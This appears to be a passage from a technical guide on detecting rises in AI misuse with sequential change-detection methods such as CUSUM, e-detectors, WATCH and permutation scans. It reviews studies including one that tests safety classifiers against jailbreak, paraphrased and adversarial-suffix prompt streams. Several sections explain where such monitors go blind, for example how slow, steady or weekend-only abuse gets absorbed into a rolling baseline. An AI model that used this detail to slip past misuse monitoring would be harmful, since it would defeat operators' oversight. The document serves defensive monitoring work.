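The mixture and the adaptive CUSUM keep their false-alarm bound for the same reason, and Shin and colleagues turn that reason into a definition. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

when nothing has changed, for every stopping time τ, meaning every rule that decides when to stop using only the data so far. In the casino, M is the gamblers' combined money and τ is the number of dollars they have brought in. If the operator raises an alarm when M reaches γ, the ARL is therefore at least γ, as in the casino proof.

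The gamblers can use anything they have already seen to decide how to bet. They can change the multiplier every night, follow a hunch, or ask a language model for advice. Under normal conditions, they cannot expect to end up with more money than they brought, as long as they place each bet before seeing the next observation and the bet pays on average no more than it costs. A gambler who adjusts the bet after seeing the observation can profit from noise alone, as the GLR example showed.

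Shin and colleagues also allow for an adversary who sees all the earlier data before choosing when the change comes and what follows it. The ARL guarantee still holds because it concerns only normal traffic, but their delay results require assumptions about the data after the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) narrows that gap for some kinds of data by proving matching upper and lower bounds on the delay.

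An example in *E-detectors* shows how little we need to assume about a change to detect it. Shin and colleagues tracked the points margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons. They defined normal as an average margin of −1 or lower, looked for any average above +1, and assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

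*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that an ARL constrains only the average time to a false alarm, so false alarms can still bunch at the start. For example, a rule that gives a false alarm on day 1 half the time, and otherwise waits 2,000 days, has an ARL of about 1,000. E-detectors rule this out because they have the same limit as the region CUSUMs on the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period. With γ at 1,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3%.

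### Monitoring by betting

So far the gamblers have bet only on the number of flags. In October 2026, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let them bet on the content of texts and images. Before each new observation arrives, the bettor proposes a "witness function" f, which scores observations and should give higher scores after the change than before it. The return on the bet is the new observation's score minus the average score under normal conditions. The detector then updates

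M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ × return),

with a betting fraction λ of 0.5 in the experiments.

This is an e-detector only if the bettor knows the exact normal average of every function it might propose. Nobody knows these averages for text, so the researchers estimate them from a calibration set of m normal observations. They call the result an asymptotic e-detector and prove that its ARL is at least γ in the limit as m grows. The proof requires bounded scores, a family of witness functions that isn't too rich, a technical condition on the alarm times, and calibration data that are independent of the stream and that the bettor never uses to choose a function. It doesn't establish how large m has to be.

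The simulations ran 2,000 normal streams per setting, with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000. The measured ARL exceeded the target in every setting except the one with a calibration set of 10 and a target of 10,000. The experiments therefore used a calibration set of 30.

However, those figures average over many calibration sets, and an operator has only one. In the simulation with a fixed witness function, scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.22, so the average of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.04. If that average is one standard error too low, as it will be for about one set in six, the payoff of every bet is 2% too high. A detector with a target of 1,000 would then probably raise a false alarm after about 200 observations.

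Rare events make this much worse. If 0.2% of conversations are flagged, a calibration set of 30 has a 94% chance of containing no flags. In that case, a bettor who bets on flags would never lose money, M would grow by at least one per conversation, and a detector with a target of 1,000 would be certain to raise an alarm by conversation 1,000. A set of 30 may be enough for common features of text, but calibrating for misuse flags takes tens of thousands of normal conversations.

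Zhou and colleagues compared several bettors. Each estimates when the data changed, then trains a simple classifier to separate earlier observations from later ones and uses it as the witness function. One bettor uses embeddings, another uses features that a second network extracts from the embeddings, and a third uses concepts. To find the concepts, the language model GPT-4.1 mini lists key phrases for every past observation, and software groups these into topics and finds the ones whose frequency has shifted most. GPT-4.1 mini then turns those topics into yes-or-no questions and answers each question for every observation, and a statistical test selects up to four questions to bet on. An ensemble averages the embedding and concept detectors, which is valid because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector.

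The tests used three sources of data, with two separate shifts in the photographs:

| Data stream | What changed | Share before → after | Fastest adaptive bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance | 52% → 88% | Concepts |
| Bird photographs | Birds with yellow bills | 17% → 64% | Ensemble, then concepts |
| Bird photographs | Birds with white crowns | 30% → 95% | Ensemble, then concepts, by a small margin |
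| Edits to AI-drafted clinical notes | Update of the drafting model | not known | Ensemble and embeddings |

The researchers created the first three shifts by oversampling. The fourth was real and came from rheumatology notes at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a supplier updated its model in February 2026.

Concepts worked better than embeddings when one nameable feature changed. In the reviews, the concept bettor soon settled on whether a review mentioned the atmosphere, and was only slightly slower than a detector that was given the true direction of the shift in embedding space. A fixed monitor that was given a written description of the right change was surprisingly slow, probably because the embedding of that description gave a poor direction. When birds with white crowns became more common, embeddings did about as well as concepts.

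Embeddings worked better than concepts on the clinical notes, because the update made the drafts more concise and changed their whole structure, which a few yes-or-no concept questions captured less well. The hospital's AI team still found the concepts more useful, because they showed what had changed. For example, questions about removing unneeded content applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it, which matched doctors' impressions that the drafts had improved.

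Such a concept can be a correlate of the change rather than its cause. The bettor selects questions whose answers shifted, so it can select anything that moves together with the real cause. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend expert interpretation. In their hospital data, doctors might delete less because the drafts are better or because they have stopped checking them carefully, and the same concept would shift either way. If a jailbreak spread through a Portuguese-language forum, a misuse monitor might detect that more users were writing in Portuguese. The alarm would be justified, but restricting Portuguese would be the wrong response.

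The concept detector also needs the language model that answers its questions to stay the same, because a silent update could look like a change in the data. It is also fairly expensive, with a median cost of $2.26 for a stream of 350 reviews and $13.59 for 250 clinical notes. At the reviews' cost per item, monitoring 100,000 conversations a day would cost about $650 a day, and probably more, because the model has to answer each new question for all the earlier observations. An operator could limit the cost by running the detector only on flagged conversations, where misuse is common enough for the shares to shift by tens of percentage points, as they did in these tests.

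## When the normal misuse rate is unknown or moving

*Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) proves that the false-alarm bound holds for both the CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule even if we guess the size of a rise wrong. The bound no longer holds if we set the normal misuse rate too low, because the daily likelihood ratio then averages more than 1 even when misuse has not risen.

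The CUSUM on the total shows how little error it takes. It is tuned to a rise from 200 flags a day to 210, so each flag adds ln 1.05, or 0.0488 nats, and each day subtracts 10. If the true normal average is ν flags a day, the sum changes on average by

0.0488 ν − 10

nats a day, which is positive once ν exceeds 205. From then on the sum climbs towards the threshold although nothing has happened. With a threshold of 6.9, the ARL is about 9,000 days if the baseline of 200 is right, 1,100 days if the true average is 202, and only 120 days if it is 205. A classifier update that wrongly flags six more conversations in every 100,000 is enough to push the average past 205.

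An operator who estimates the baseline from one week of flags has roughly a one-in-six chance of setting it more than 5 flags too low. Using four weeks reduces that chance to about 3%, provided the true rate stays constant.

### How the error shortens the ARL

The CUSUM on the five cells, which is tuned to detect a tripling of the rate, is less affected by an error in the normal rate. If the true normal average is 6 flags a day instead of 5, the sum still falls by 3.4 nats on an average day and keeps returning to zero. But chance runs of high counts reach the threshold more often, and a small extension of the casino proof shows how much more often.

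The idea is to look for a power θ that makes the bets fair again, so that e^(θZ) averages 1 on a normal day. For Poisson counts with a true mean of ν, an assumed baseline of μ and a multiplier of r, this gives the moment equation

ν (r^θ − 1) = θ (r − 1) μ.

If the baseline is right, θ = 1. For the five cells the equation is 6(3^θ − 1) = 10θ, and its positive solution is θ = 0.71. Now let each gambler's bet pay e^(θZ) instead of e^Z. The bets are fair, and when W reaches b the richest gambler has at least e^(θb) dollars, so the rest of the proof goes through and gives

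ARL ≥ e^(θb).

*An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds of this exponential form for a related family of tests, so the loss doesn't come only from a cautious proof. With b = 14.5, an error of one flag a day cuts the guarantee for the five cells 65-fold, from about 2 million days to 31,000.

The damage depends heavily on the size of rise the CUSUM is tuned to. Here the true normal rate is 20% above the assumed baseline, and b is 14.5:

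| CUSUM tuned to | Baseline error at which the sum drifts upward | θ with a 20% error | Guaranteed ARL for one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold rise | 149% | 0.82 | 140,000 days |
| Tripling | 82% | 0.71 | 31,000 days |
| Doubling | 44% | 0.52 | 1,800 days |
| 50% rise | 23% | 0.13 | 7 days |
| 5% rise | 2.5% | no positive solution | none |

Tuning a detector to small rises also makes it sensitive to small errors in the baseline. An operator who doesn't know the baseline to within a few per cent shouldn't try to detect a 5% rise, whatever the threshold. When the sum drifts upward, the ARL grows only in proportion to the threshold b, so raising b only delays the false alarm.

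A baseline error also does more harm when all the regions share it. Suppose all 2,000 regions have CUSUMs tuned to a tripling. The guarantee for the whole detector falls from about 1,000 days to 960 if one region's baseline is a sixth too low, but to 15 days if every region's is. A change in the classifier or the model can easily cause a shared error.

### Longer histories and wider thresholds

Baselines can also be wrong by chance. Suppose the operator estimates each region's baseline from its last 28 days, and every region normally has 5 flags a day. The estimates are typically off by about 8%, and across 2,000 regions some are off by much more. The detector's guarantee falls from 1,000 days to roughly 100, mostly because of the regions whose baselines are far too low. Using four months of history would raise it to about 600 days, and a year to about 850. Alternatively, the operator could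 keep the 28 days and raise the threshold from 14.5 to about 18.5, which would delay detection of a tripling by 0.6 days.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied how estimating the baseline from past data affects a CUSUM on bell-shaped measurements with an intended average run length (ARL) of 100. Only about half of the charts reached that ARL. With 50 past observations, more than a fifth had an ARL below 50, and even with 1,000, the actual ARL varied substantially.

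Averaging over many possible histories can hide this, because a baseline that is too high produces a very large average run length (ARL), which pulls the average up. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the ARL increases. The operator has only one history, so the relevant ARL is the one given that history.

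Gandy and Kvaløy correct for estimation error by simulating it. They treat the estimated normal distribution as the truth, draw many artificial histories from it and estimate a baseline from each. For each history, they compare the threshold that the estimated baseline implies with the correct one, then raise the real threshold enough to cover 90% of the errors. In their simulations, the adjusted charts reached the intended ARL in about 90% of cases and detected changes only slightly more slowly. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends having at least 100 groups of past measurements before relying on a firm guarantee from its own chart.

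A wider threshold misses rises that are too small or too short to supply the extra evidence it requires. A long history gives a more precise baseline than a short one, but it may describe traffic that no longer exists. Any misuse that went on throughout the history becomes part of the baseline.

Estimating the normal rate from a very short history works worst when counts are low. A rule that US health departments have used takes the last seven counts and raises an alarm when the next one is more than three standard deviations above their average. Its nominal false-alarm probability is 0.135%, but Allévius and Höhle give an example where the actual probability was 0.68% for counts averaging about 7, and 9.5% after they divided the counts by four. The cells in the running example average one flag a day, which is lower than in either case.

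### Flags that arrive in bursts

The baseline can be exactly right and the guarantee still fail, because flags from one account tend to come together. Suppose the five cells still average 5 flags a day, but the flags arrive in bursts of five from single accounts, with one burst a day on average. The moment equation becomes

3^(5θ) − 1 = 10θ,

and θ = 1/5 solves it, since 3 − 1 = 2. The exponent falls to a fifth of its value. With b = 14.5, the guarantee for the region drops from 2 million days to 18. The actual ARL is longer, at about four months, but 2,000 regions like this would keep the operator busy with false alarms every day.

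The operator can fix this by counting flagged accounts instead of flags, with each account counted at most once a day in each region. The normal count is then 1 a day and follows a Poisson distribution again, so the guarantee holds again. Detection is slower, however. If the number of flagged accounts triples, the region gains 1.30 nats a day instead of 6.48 and takes about 11 days to reach the threshold instead of 2.2. The 2.2-day figure was too optimistic because four of every five flags added no new information.

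Counting accounts has several limits:

- It treats heavier use by the same accounts as normal. If one account goes from five harmful requests a day to 500, the count stays at 1.
- One person can open many accounts, and many people can copy one jailbreak from a forum. Either way the accounts are no longer independent.
- The same account may return every day. Counting it only once a month would fix the dependence, but a campaign by a fixed group of accounts would then disappear after its first day.
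- A business customer may have thousands of users behind a single account.

One can also keep counting flags and correct for their extra variance. Allévius and Höhle describe the Farrington algorithm, which is popular with European health institutes and fits a Poisson model with an additional dispersion factor. A later version uses the negative binomial distribution, which has a longer tail. For bursts of exactly five flags, the variance is five times the mean, and dividing the evidence by five restores the bound exactly.

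Real bursts vary in size, so the variance alone isn't enough to set the correction. Suppose four single flags arrive on an average day, plus a burst of 20 about once every 20 days. The mean is still 5 and the variance is 24, so the correction factor would be 4.8. But the moment equation's solution is 0.12, well below 1/4.8, because very high counts come mostly from the rare large bursts. After the correction, the region's guarantee would be about 3,900 days instead of 2 million. I would not trust a dispersion factor here without a cap on how much any one account can contribute.

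### Weekdays, trends and rolling baselines

Dividing by exposure removes changes in the volume of traffic, but the share of conversations flagged can also follow a regular cycle. Suppose the number of conversations is the same every day, but flags average 220 a day on weekdays and 150 a day at weekends. A single baseline of 200 matches the average over the week, but the CUSUM on the total still climbs to about 3.7 nats by an ordinary Friday, more than halfway to its threshold of 6.9.

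Xing, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation of sliding baseline methods for spatial estimation for cluster detection*, measured the effect on three years of visits to US military clinics in Texas. They scanned each day separately and counted clusters with a p-value of 0.003 or less, which should occur by chance on about 0.3 days in 100. These are the clusters per 100 weekdays when they located patients by clinic:

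| Baseline | Rash | Respiratory complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 28 days | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Last 28 days, weekdays and weekends separate | 0.9 | 13.9 |
| Average of the last 56 days | 2.0 | 25.3 |

Nobody knew which clusters were real outbreaks, but Texas probably did not have a new respiratory outbreak every week. Averaging weekdays and weekends separately helped, but doubling the history made the respiratory results worse, probably because the season had changed. When Xing and colleagues added artificial outbreaks of 100 cases and allowed two background clusters per 100 days, the separate averages also detected more of the outbreaks, 55% compared with 37% for the plain average.

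A baseline that adjusts for day of the week treats misuse that follows a weekly schedule as normal. If a group runs its campaign only at weekends, then after four weeks every weekend in a 28-day baseline includes the campaign.

A rolling baseline also absorbs slow growth. In the earlier example, flags in the five cells rose by one a day each week, and a bank of CUSUMs with a fixed baseline raised an alarm on about day 32. A baseline that averages 28 days, with a two-day gap before the day under test, as in the Texas study, would trail the current rate by about 2.4 flags a day. The CUSUM tuned to a 50% rise would climb by about 8 nats and then fall, because 2.4 flags is a shrinking fraction of the growing count. Ignoring chance variation, the detector would never raise an alarm, although after a year the cells would have 57 flags a day instead of 5. Even misuse that doubles every 60 days stays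 only about 20% above such a baseline.

Explicit trend models absorb even more of a real rise in misuse into the baseline, because they project past growth into the future. The Farrington algorithm sensibly limits this by including a trend only if it is statistically significant, the history covers at least three years, and the forecast stays below the highest past count. Few operators have three years of comparable flags, so most can't meet the history requirement.

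### Replaying quiet traffic

Setting the threshold by replaying past traffic, instead of modelling bursts and weekday patterns, accounts for the actual dependence in the traffic and for errors in the estimated baselines. But it also treats as normal any rise no larger than those in the quiet period, whether or not those earlier rises were harmless.

The period also has to be long. If 180 days pass without a false alarm, the true ARL could still be as short as 60 days, because a detector with a 60-day ARL goes 180 days without a false alarm about 5% of the time. An operator who picks a period because it looks calm will set the threshold too low.

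### Comparing each region with the rest

The space-time permutation scan needs neither a baseline model nor exposure. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, developed it for emergency-department visits in New York City, where nobody knew how many people each hospital served. For each area and day, the expected count is

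(area's total over the period × day's total over all areas) / grand total.

The method computes a p-value by shuffling the dates among the cases, as TreeScan does. This assumes that each area's share of cases is the same every day. If areas have different weekly patterns, the method can shuffle dates separately among Monday cases, Tuesday cases and so on.

Kulldorff and colleagues replayed a year of diarrhoea visits, using a 30-day study period and searching for outbreaks lasting up to seven days. Across the hospital and home-address analyses, they found eight signals so strong that chance alone should produce one like them about once a year or less. The strongest home-address signal came just before a sharp citywide increase and had 63 cases where 34.7 were expected. They consider four of the five strongest signals likely precursors of citywide outbreaks. Early trials also produced strong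 signals that were due only to hospitals with missing data, and an operator whose logging fails in some cells should expect similar false signals.

Like Kulldorff's original statistic, the method treats a rise that affects all areas equally as normal. If a local rise lasts, it also raises the expected count, which makes the rise harder to detect. Suppose flags in the five cells triple and stay at that level. After one week, the last seven days have 105 flags against 53 expected, and the score is about 19 nats. After two weeks, the expected number has risen to 69 and the score has fallen to 8. After three weeks the score is 2, and after 30 days the rise fills the whole study period and can't be detected. The method can therefore detect a lasting local rise only early on, but simulations by Costa and Kulldorff suggest that signals lasting only one day may be false.

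The scan ignores exposure, so growth in a topic's traffic can also trigger it. An operator who has conversation counts could keep the scan as a check on whether a rise is local.

### Learning what normal looks like from a sample

Some methods compare new data with old instead of relying on a normal rate set in advance. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) estimates the distributions before and after a change from the data and limits the probability of a false alarm over a planned period. Its result on detection speed applies only when a long enough stretch of unchanged data comes first. A change during that stretch makes the old and new data harder to tell apart. The theory also assumes that the normal rate is constant, so harmless drift counts as a change.

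*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to allow for harmless drift. The method starts from a calibration sample of normal data and scores how strange each observation looks. The p-value of a new observation is the share of scores at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a gambler who bets that they will be unusually low or high can't expect to profit. The gambler's fortune is called a conformal test martingale. Under normal conditions, the probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c.

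An ordinary conformal martingale responds to any change, including a harmless change in the mix of inputs. WATCH therefore runs two. The first monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The second martingale tests whether outcomes still depend on inputs as before, after this reweighting. If only the second raises an alarm, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs may have shifted too far for reweighting to work.

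Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a set of images, some of which they had brightened. After a mild change, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm and WATCH did not, though WATCH did raise one when 70% of the images had the strongest corruption. For harmful shifts in three tabular datasets, WATCH took 116 to 190 observations on average to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks prediction errors directly with a similar false-alarm limit. When the researchers used Shiryaev-Roberts restarts for the bets, which limit the ARL instead, the advantage over the corresponding older method was much smaller and disappeared on one dataset.

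A correction to the paper added an assumption that the guarantee needs, which is that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The covariate-shift case that WATCH tests satisfies this assumption. In practice, however, the method reuses one fixed calibration sample after a shift, and the bound then holds only if that sample matches the true distribution of scores. Asymptotic e-detectors need the same large-sample condition.

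For misuse, what WATCH detects depends on what the operator treats as the input. If the input is only the cell and the outcome is the flag, WATCH adjusts for a changing mix of topics and still reacts when the share flagged rises within a cell. This is close to dividing by exposure. If the input is the full prompt, and the classifier reads only prompts, an unchanged classifier always gives the same prompt the same flag. Every rise in misuse is then a change in the inputs, and WATCH will adapt to it as long as the new harmful prompts resemble old ones. It would still detect a change in the classifier. WATCH on full prompts is therefore a poor misuse alarm, but a promising way to separate changes in measurement from changes in behaviour.

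The bets in the published experiments also work poorly when flags are rare. If the score is whether a conversation is flagged, these bets could gain at most about 0.06 nats a day from the tripling in the five cells, compared with 6.48 for CUSUM. Bets aimed at very small p-values would do better, as would using a classifier's continuous score instead of the flag.

### Why the data cannot settle it

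Suppose flags in the five cells rise slowly from 5 a day to 10 over a year. People may have started to phrase harmless questions in a way that triggers the classifier, or misuse may have grown. If the daily counts have the same probability distribution in both cases, any detector that uses only those counts has the same chance of raising an alarm by any given day. A detector that is unlikely to raise a false alarm in the first case is therefore equally unlikely to detect the growth in misuse in the second.

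The operator has to add an assumption about how harmless drift differs from misuse. A rolling baseline assumes that harmless drift is slower. The permutation scan assumes that it affects all cells alike, and WATCH assumes that it changes the inputs but not how outcomes depend on them. Each assumption fails if an abuser's activity changes in the way the method attributes to harmless drift.

The operator can make such an assumption explicit by setting a ceiling on the normal rate. If the normal average in the five cells never exceeds 6 flags a day, the CUSUM can use 6 as its baseline. The likelihood ratio then averages at most 1 for any normal rate up to 6, even if that rate changes from day to day, so the bound on the ARL holds for independent Poisson flags. A tripling from 5 to 15 takes about 3.2 days to detect instead of 2.2. A rise to 7.5 takes about 84 days instead of 27, and a rise to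 6 is treated as normal however long it lasts. A fixed ceiling seems preferable to an adaptive baseline with unstated limits, at least for regions where a slow rise would be serious.

Reading a random sample of flags helps for a different reason: it adds data that differ between the two worlds.

### When the history already contains misuse

A baseline estimated from past data includes any abuse that was under way at the time. If the five cells had 15 flags a day during one of the four weeks in the history, the estimated baseline is 7.5 flags a day instead of 5. A new tripling to 15 then looks like a doubling, so the CUSUM gains 1.5 nats a day instead of 6.5, and detection takes about ten days instead of two. Abuse that has been steady from the beginning never causes an alarm.

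The two-day gap in the Texas study keeps an outbreak's newest cases out of the baseline, but older cases remain in it. The Farrington algorithm reduces the influence of older outbreaks by fitting its model once, giving less weight to unusually high past counts, and fitting it again. The permutation scan has no gap, so cases on the days being tested raise the expected counts for those days.

Removing high counts makes the baseline too low, because some of them occur by chance. If the operator drops every day with 9 or more flags from a normal history of the five cells, the baseline falls from 5 to about 4.65, which cuts the region's guaranteed ARL about fivefold at b = 14.5. It is safer to leave out only periods that reviewers have confirmed as misuse, and to choose them by date rather than by count.

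### When the response changes the traffic

An operator who acts on alarms changes the data the detector receives next. Suppose the operator bans accounts after an alarm, and flags in the five cells fall to 3 a day for a month. A rolling baseline falls too. When flags return to their usual 5 a day, the true rate is 67% above the baseline, and the region's guaranteed ARL falls to about ten days. Blocking can also increase flags, if people whose requests fail try again in different words.

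Hospitals have the same problem with algorithms that predict risk. If doctors treat the patients an algorithm flags as likely to develop sepsis, fewer of them develop it, which makes the algorithm look wrong even though its warnings helped. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a hospital can validly monitor an algorithm using only untreated patients if either of two conditions holds. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. The other is that any bias from looking only at untreated patients stays constant over time. Even then, the hospital has to compare patients with the same predicted risk, because overall error rates can mislead. The procedure also assumes that the initial data contain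 no change, so it doesn't solve the problem of a contaminated history.

An operator could do the equivalent by monitoring only accounts it hasn't restricted and comparing those with similar classifier scores. The first condition is doubtful if investigators use information that the detector doesn't record. The second is likely to fail just after an alarm, when enforcement becomes stricter.

Randomised data would avoid much of this. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare monitoring on ordinary hospital data with monitoring on patients assigned to treatments at random. They also list biases that randomising treatment may not remove, such as doctors consulting the algorithm only for difficult cases, or patients leaving because they distrust it. Randomising enforcement would mean leaving some abusers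 alone, which would be hard to defend where the possible harm is serious. An operator can instead count attempted misuse before any block takes effect, keep banned accounts' past activity in the record, and restart the baseline on the date of each major intervention. Attempts still depend on what people expect to get away with, so they may fall after a wave of bans because abusers have moved to another service or are only waiting.

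## Tests on streams from deployed models

Most of the evidence so far comes from disease surveillance, from simulated counts and from calculations that treat flags as independent. Four studies are closer to the detector's intended use because they run sequential tests on the scores, answers or errors of machine-learning models. The tests in all four are meant to detect when a stream changes, but not to identify the kind of prompt in which it changed.

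### Safety classifiers under constructed shifts

The closest study is *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, in which Leong (2026) monitored the scores of four safety classifiers. These classifiers score how likely a prompt is to be unsafe, from 0 to 1. Two were small fine-tuned models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were much larger, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of another kind. Leong tested each classifier on five such kinds, with 20 random samples of each kind and two window lengths, for a total of 800 streams.

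The main detector was a window test that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, across all score levels, between the two groups' shares of scores at or below that level. To set the threshold, Leong ran the test on 50 harmless streams, recorded the maximum statistic in each and took the 97th percentile of these maximums. With so few streams, the two highest of these maximums almost entirely determine the threshold.

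All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm. In 68 of them the alarm came before the change, and in 45 a matched stream without any change also gave one. Leaving out these cases (seven streams had both faults), 694 streams or 86.8% count as valid detections. The average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one, but it varied a lot between classifiers:

| Average delay in prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
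|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, paraphrased | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful passages in long harmless texts | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Harmful prompts with machine-optimised suffixes | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

An operator who replaces one classifier with another should therefore measure the delays again, even if the detector stays the same.

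These shifts are far larger than the one in the running example, where a tripling of flags in the five cells means that misuse has risen from about 0.1% to 0.6%. Here, the share of harmful prompts jumps from almost none to almost all. Leong fairly describes the result as detection of a constructed change in scores. Some of the constructed prompts were also faulty, because the model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes refused. The software also cut every prompt at 1,000 characters, which left only harmless material in two-thirds of the long texts.

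The false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5% per 500-prompt stream, depending on the classifier. At 100,000 conversations a day, that would mean at least 4 to 20 false alarms daily. The true rates may be higher, because one of the calibration streams contained the same prompts as the streams used to measure false alarms.

### CUSUM against the window test

A separate simulation is more informative about rare misuse. Leong mixed a constant share of harmful scores into a harmless stream, drawing the harmful ones from a bell curve fitted to DeBERTa's scores for paraphrased prompts. Each detector had a threshold meant to give a 5% chance of a false alarm. There were 20 streams at each level of contamination, from 4% to 30%:

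| Detector | Lowest contamination detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that level | Delay at 12% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window test, 100 scores | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| Exponentially weighted average | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

At 12% contamination, CUSUM detected the change in all the streams and the window test detected it in 55%. The window test also had the higher false-alarm rate, 8% compared with 6%, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain its missed detections. Every detector started at the moment of the change, so none could raise an alarm before it. This doesn't understate CUSUM's detection delay, because starting from zero is its worst case.

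The window test does badly because it discards evidence. If 12 of the last 100 scores are harmful, the gap between the two groups grows by at most about 0.12, while the thresholds in related runs were 0.19 and 0.29, so an alarm depends on luck. In the five cells, the extra misuse would widen the gap by at most 0.005. If the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the window length, the test would need a window of about 140,000 conversations, or eight weeks of traffic in those cells, whereas CUSUM on flags needs a day or two.

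Delays in live use would still be longer than those in the table. If the harmless streams were 5,000 prompts long, like the contaminated ones, a 5% chance of a false alarm implies an ARL of about 97,000 prompts, so the operator in the example would get a false alarm every day. Raising the ARL to 1,000 days would make CUSUM's delays roughly 60% longer, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the ARL.

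### A scan over time

Leong also tested a "scan martingale", whose name suggests a spatial scan. It scans possible starting times, as CUSUM does, and has no regions of prompts. Each score gets a p-value p, which is small if the score is unusually high or low compared with 500 harmless ones. A gambler's money then changes by

ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln p

nats. A new gambler starts with every prompt, only the latest 50 remain in play, and the alarm comes when one of them has ln(50/0.05), or 6.9 nats.

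On harmless traffic, this bet loses about 0.5 nats per prompt on average. A score more extreme than all 500 reference scores adds 2.7 nats. The sum therefore climbs on average only if more than about 16% of the scores are that extreme, so the method tends to miss smaller rises, as does a CUSUM tuned to too large a rise. Dropping each gambler after 50 prompts limits the method further. In the five cells, even a CUSUM tuned exactly to the tripling accumulates only 0.13 nats from 50 conversations.

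The published results fit this. When contamination of Llama Guard's scores rose to 20% over 50 prompts, the scan martingale detected it in 13% of streams and the window test in 97%. The scan martingale raised false alarms in at most 1% of harmless streams for any classifier, but Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores that served as the reference, so they could never contain a harmless prompt more unusual than those already in the reference.

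The study also included a detector that compares embeddings instead of scores. An operator would use embeddings to build cells, but this detector reduces the whole comparison to one distance, so it can't locate a change either.

### False alarms on mixed traffic

The experiments above used harmless prompts from a single collection. When Leong pooled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, the window test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

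Two runs of nominally the same CUSUM experiment gave conflicting results. In one, nearly every harmless stream gave a false alarm, while in the other the false alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong has not reconciled the two results and does not claim that CUSUM is robust, so for now CUSUM's clear win at 12% contamination applies only to uniform traffic.

Live traffic would be harder still. Leong treated every prompt in the harmless set that the classifier scored above 0.5 as misplaced and removed it, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. An operator monitoring live traffic can't leave such prompts out, because they produce the flags. Counting flags separately in each cell should help, because creative writing would then have its own baseline. The study pooled all prompts into one stream, so it didn't test this.

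One of Leong's corrections to an earlier version was to give the betting test and the window test the same reference scores. The betting test had seemed better at detecting weak contamination, but it used the average of 500 reference scores, while the window test had only 100 to compare with. When both used the same 500, the window test detected all ten streams at 30% contamination instead of four, taking 72 prompts on average compared with the betting test's 123.

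### Adding model judgements to human labels

Scores can change while misuse stays the same, and true labels can reveal this. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a model's error rate directly. Their test raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. In one experiment, they blurred handwritten digits, shifted them or drew zigzags over them. Shifting looked the least serious to a human eye, but only shifting consistently pushed the network's error past the tolerance. A test that responds to any change in the images could not have shown which changes raised the error that much.

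The drawback is that someone has to supply the labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a few human labels by adding judgements from another model. At each step in their experiments, one item had a true label and 15 others had only the model's judgement. They estimate the error rate as

η × (average error on the 15, according to the model)
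+ (error on the labelled item, according to its true label)
− η × (error on the labelled item, according to the model).

If the model exaggerates errors, the first term is too high, but the last term subtracts the same exaggeration on average. A poor model therefore makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as the weight η depends only on earlier data.

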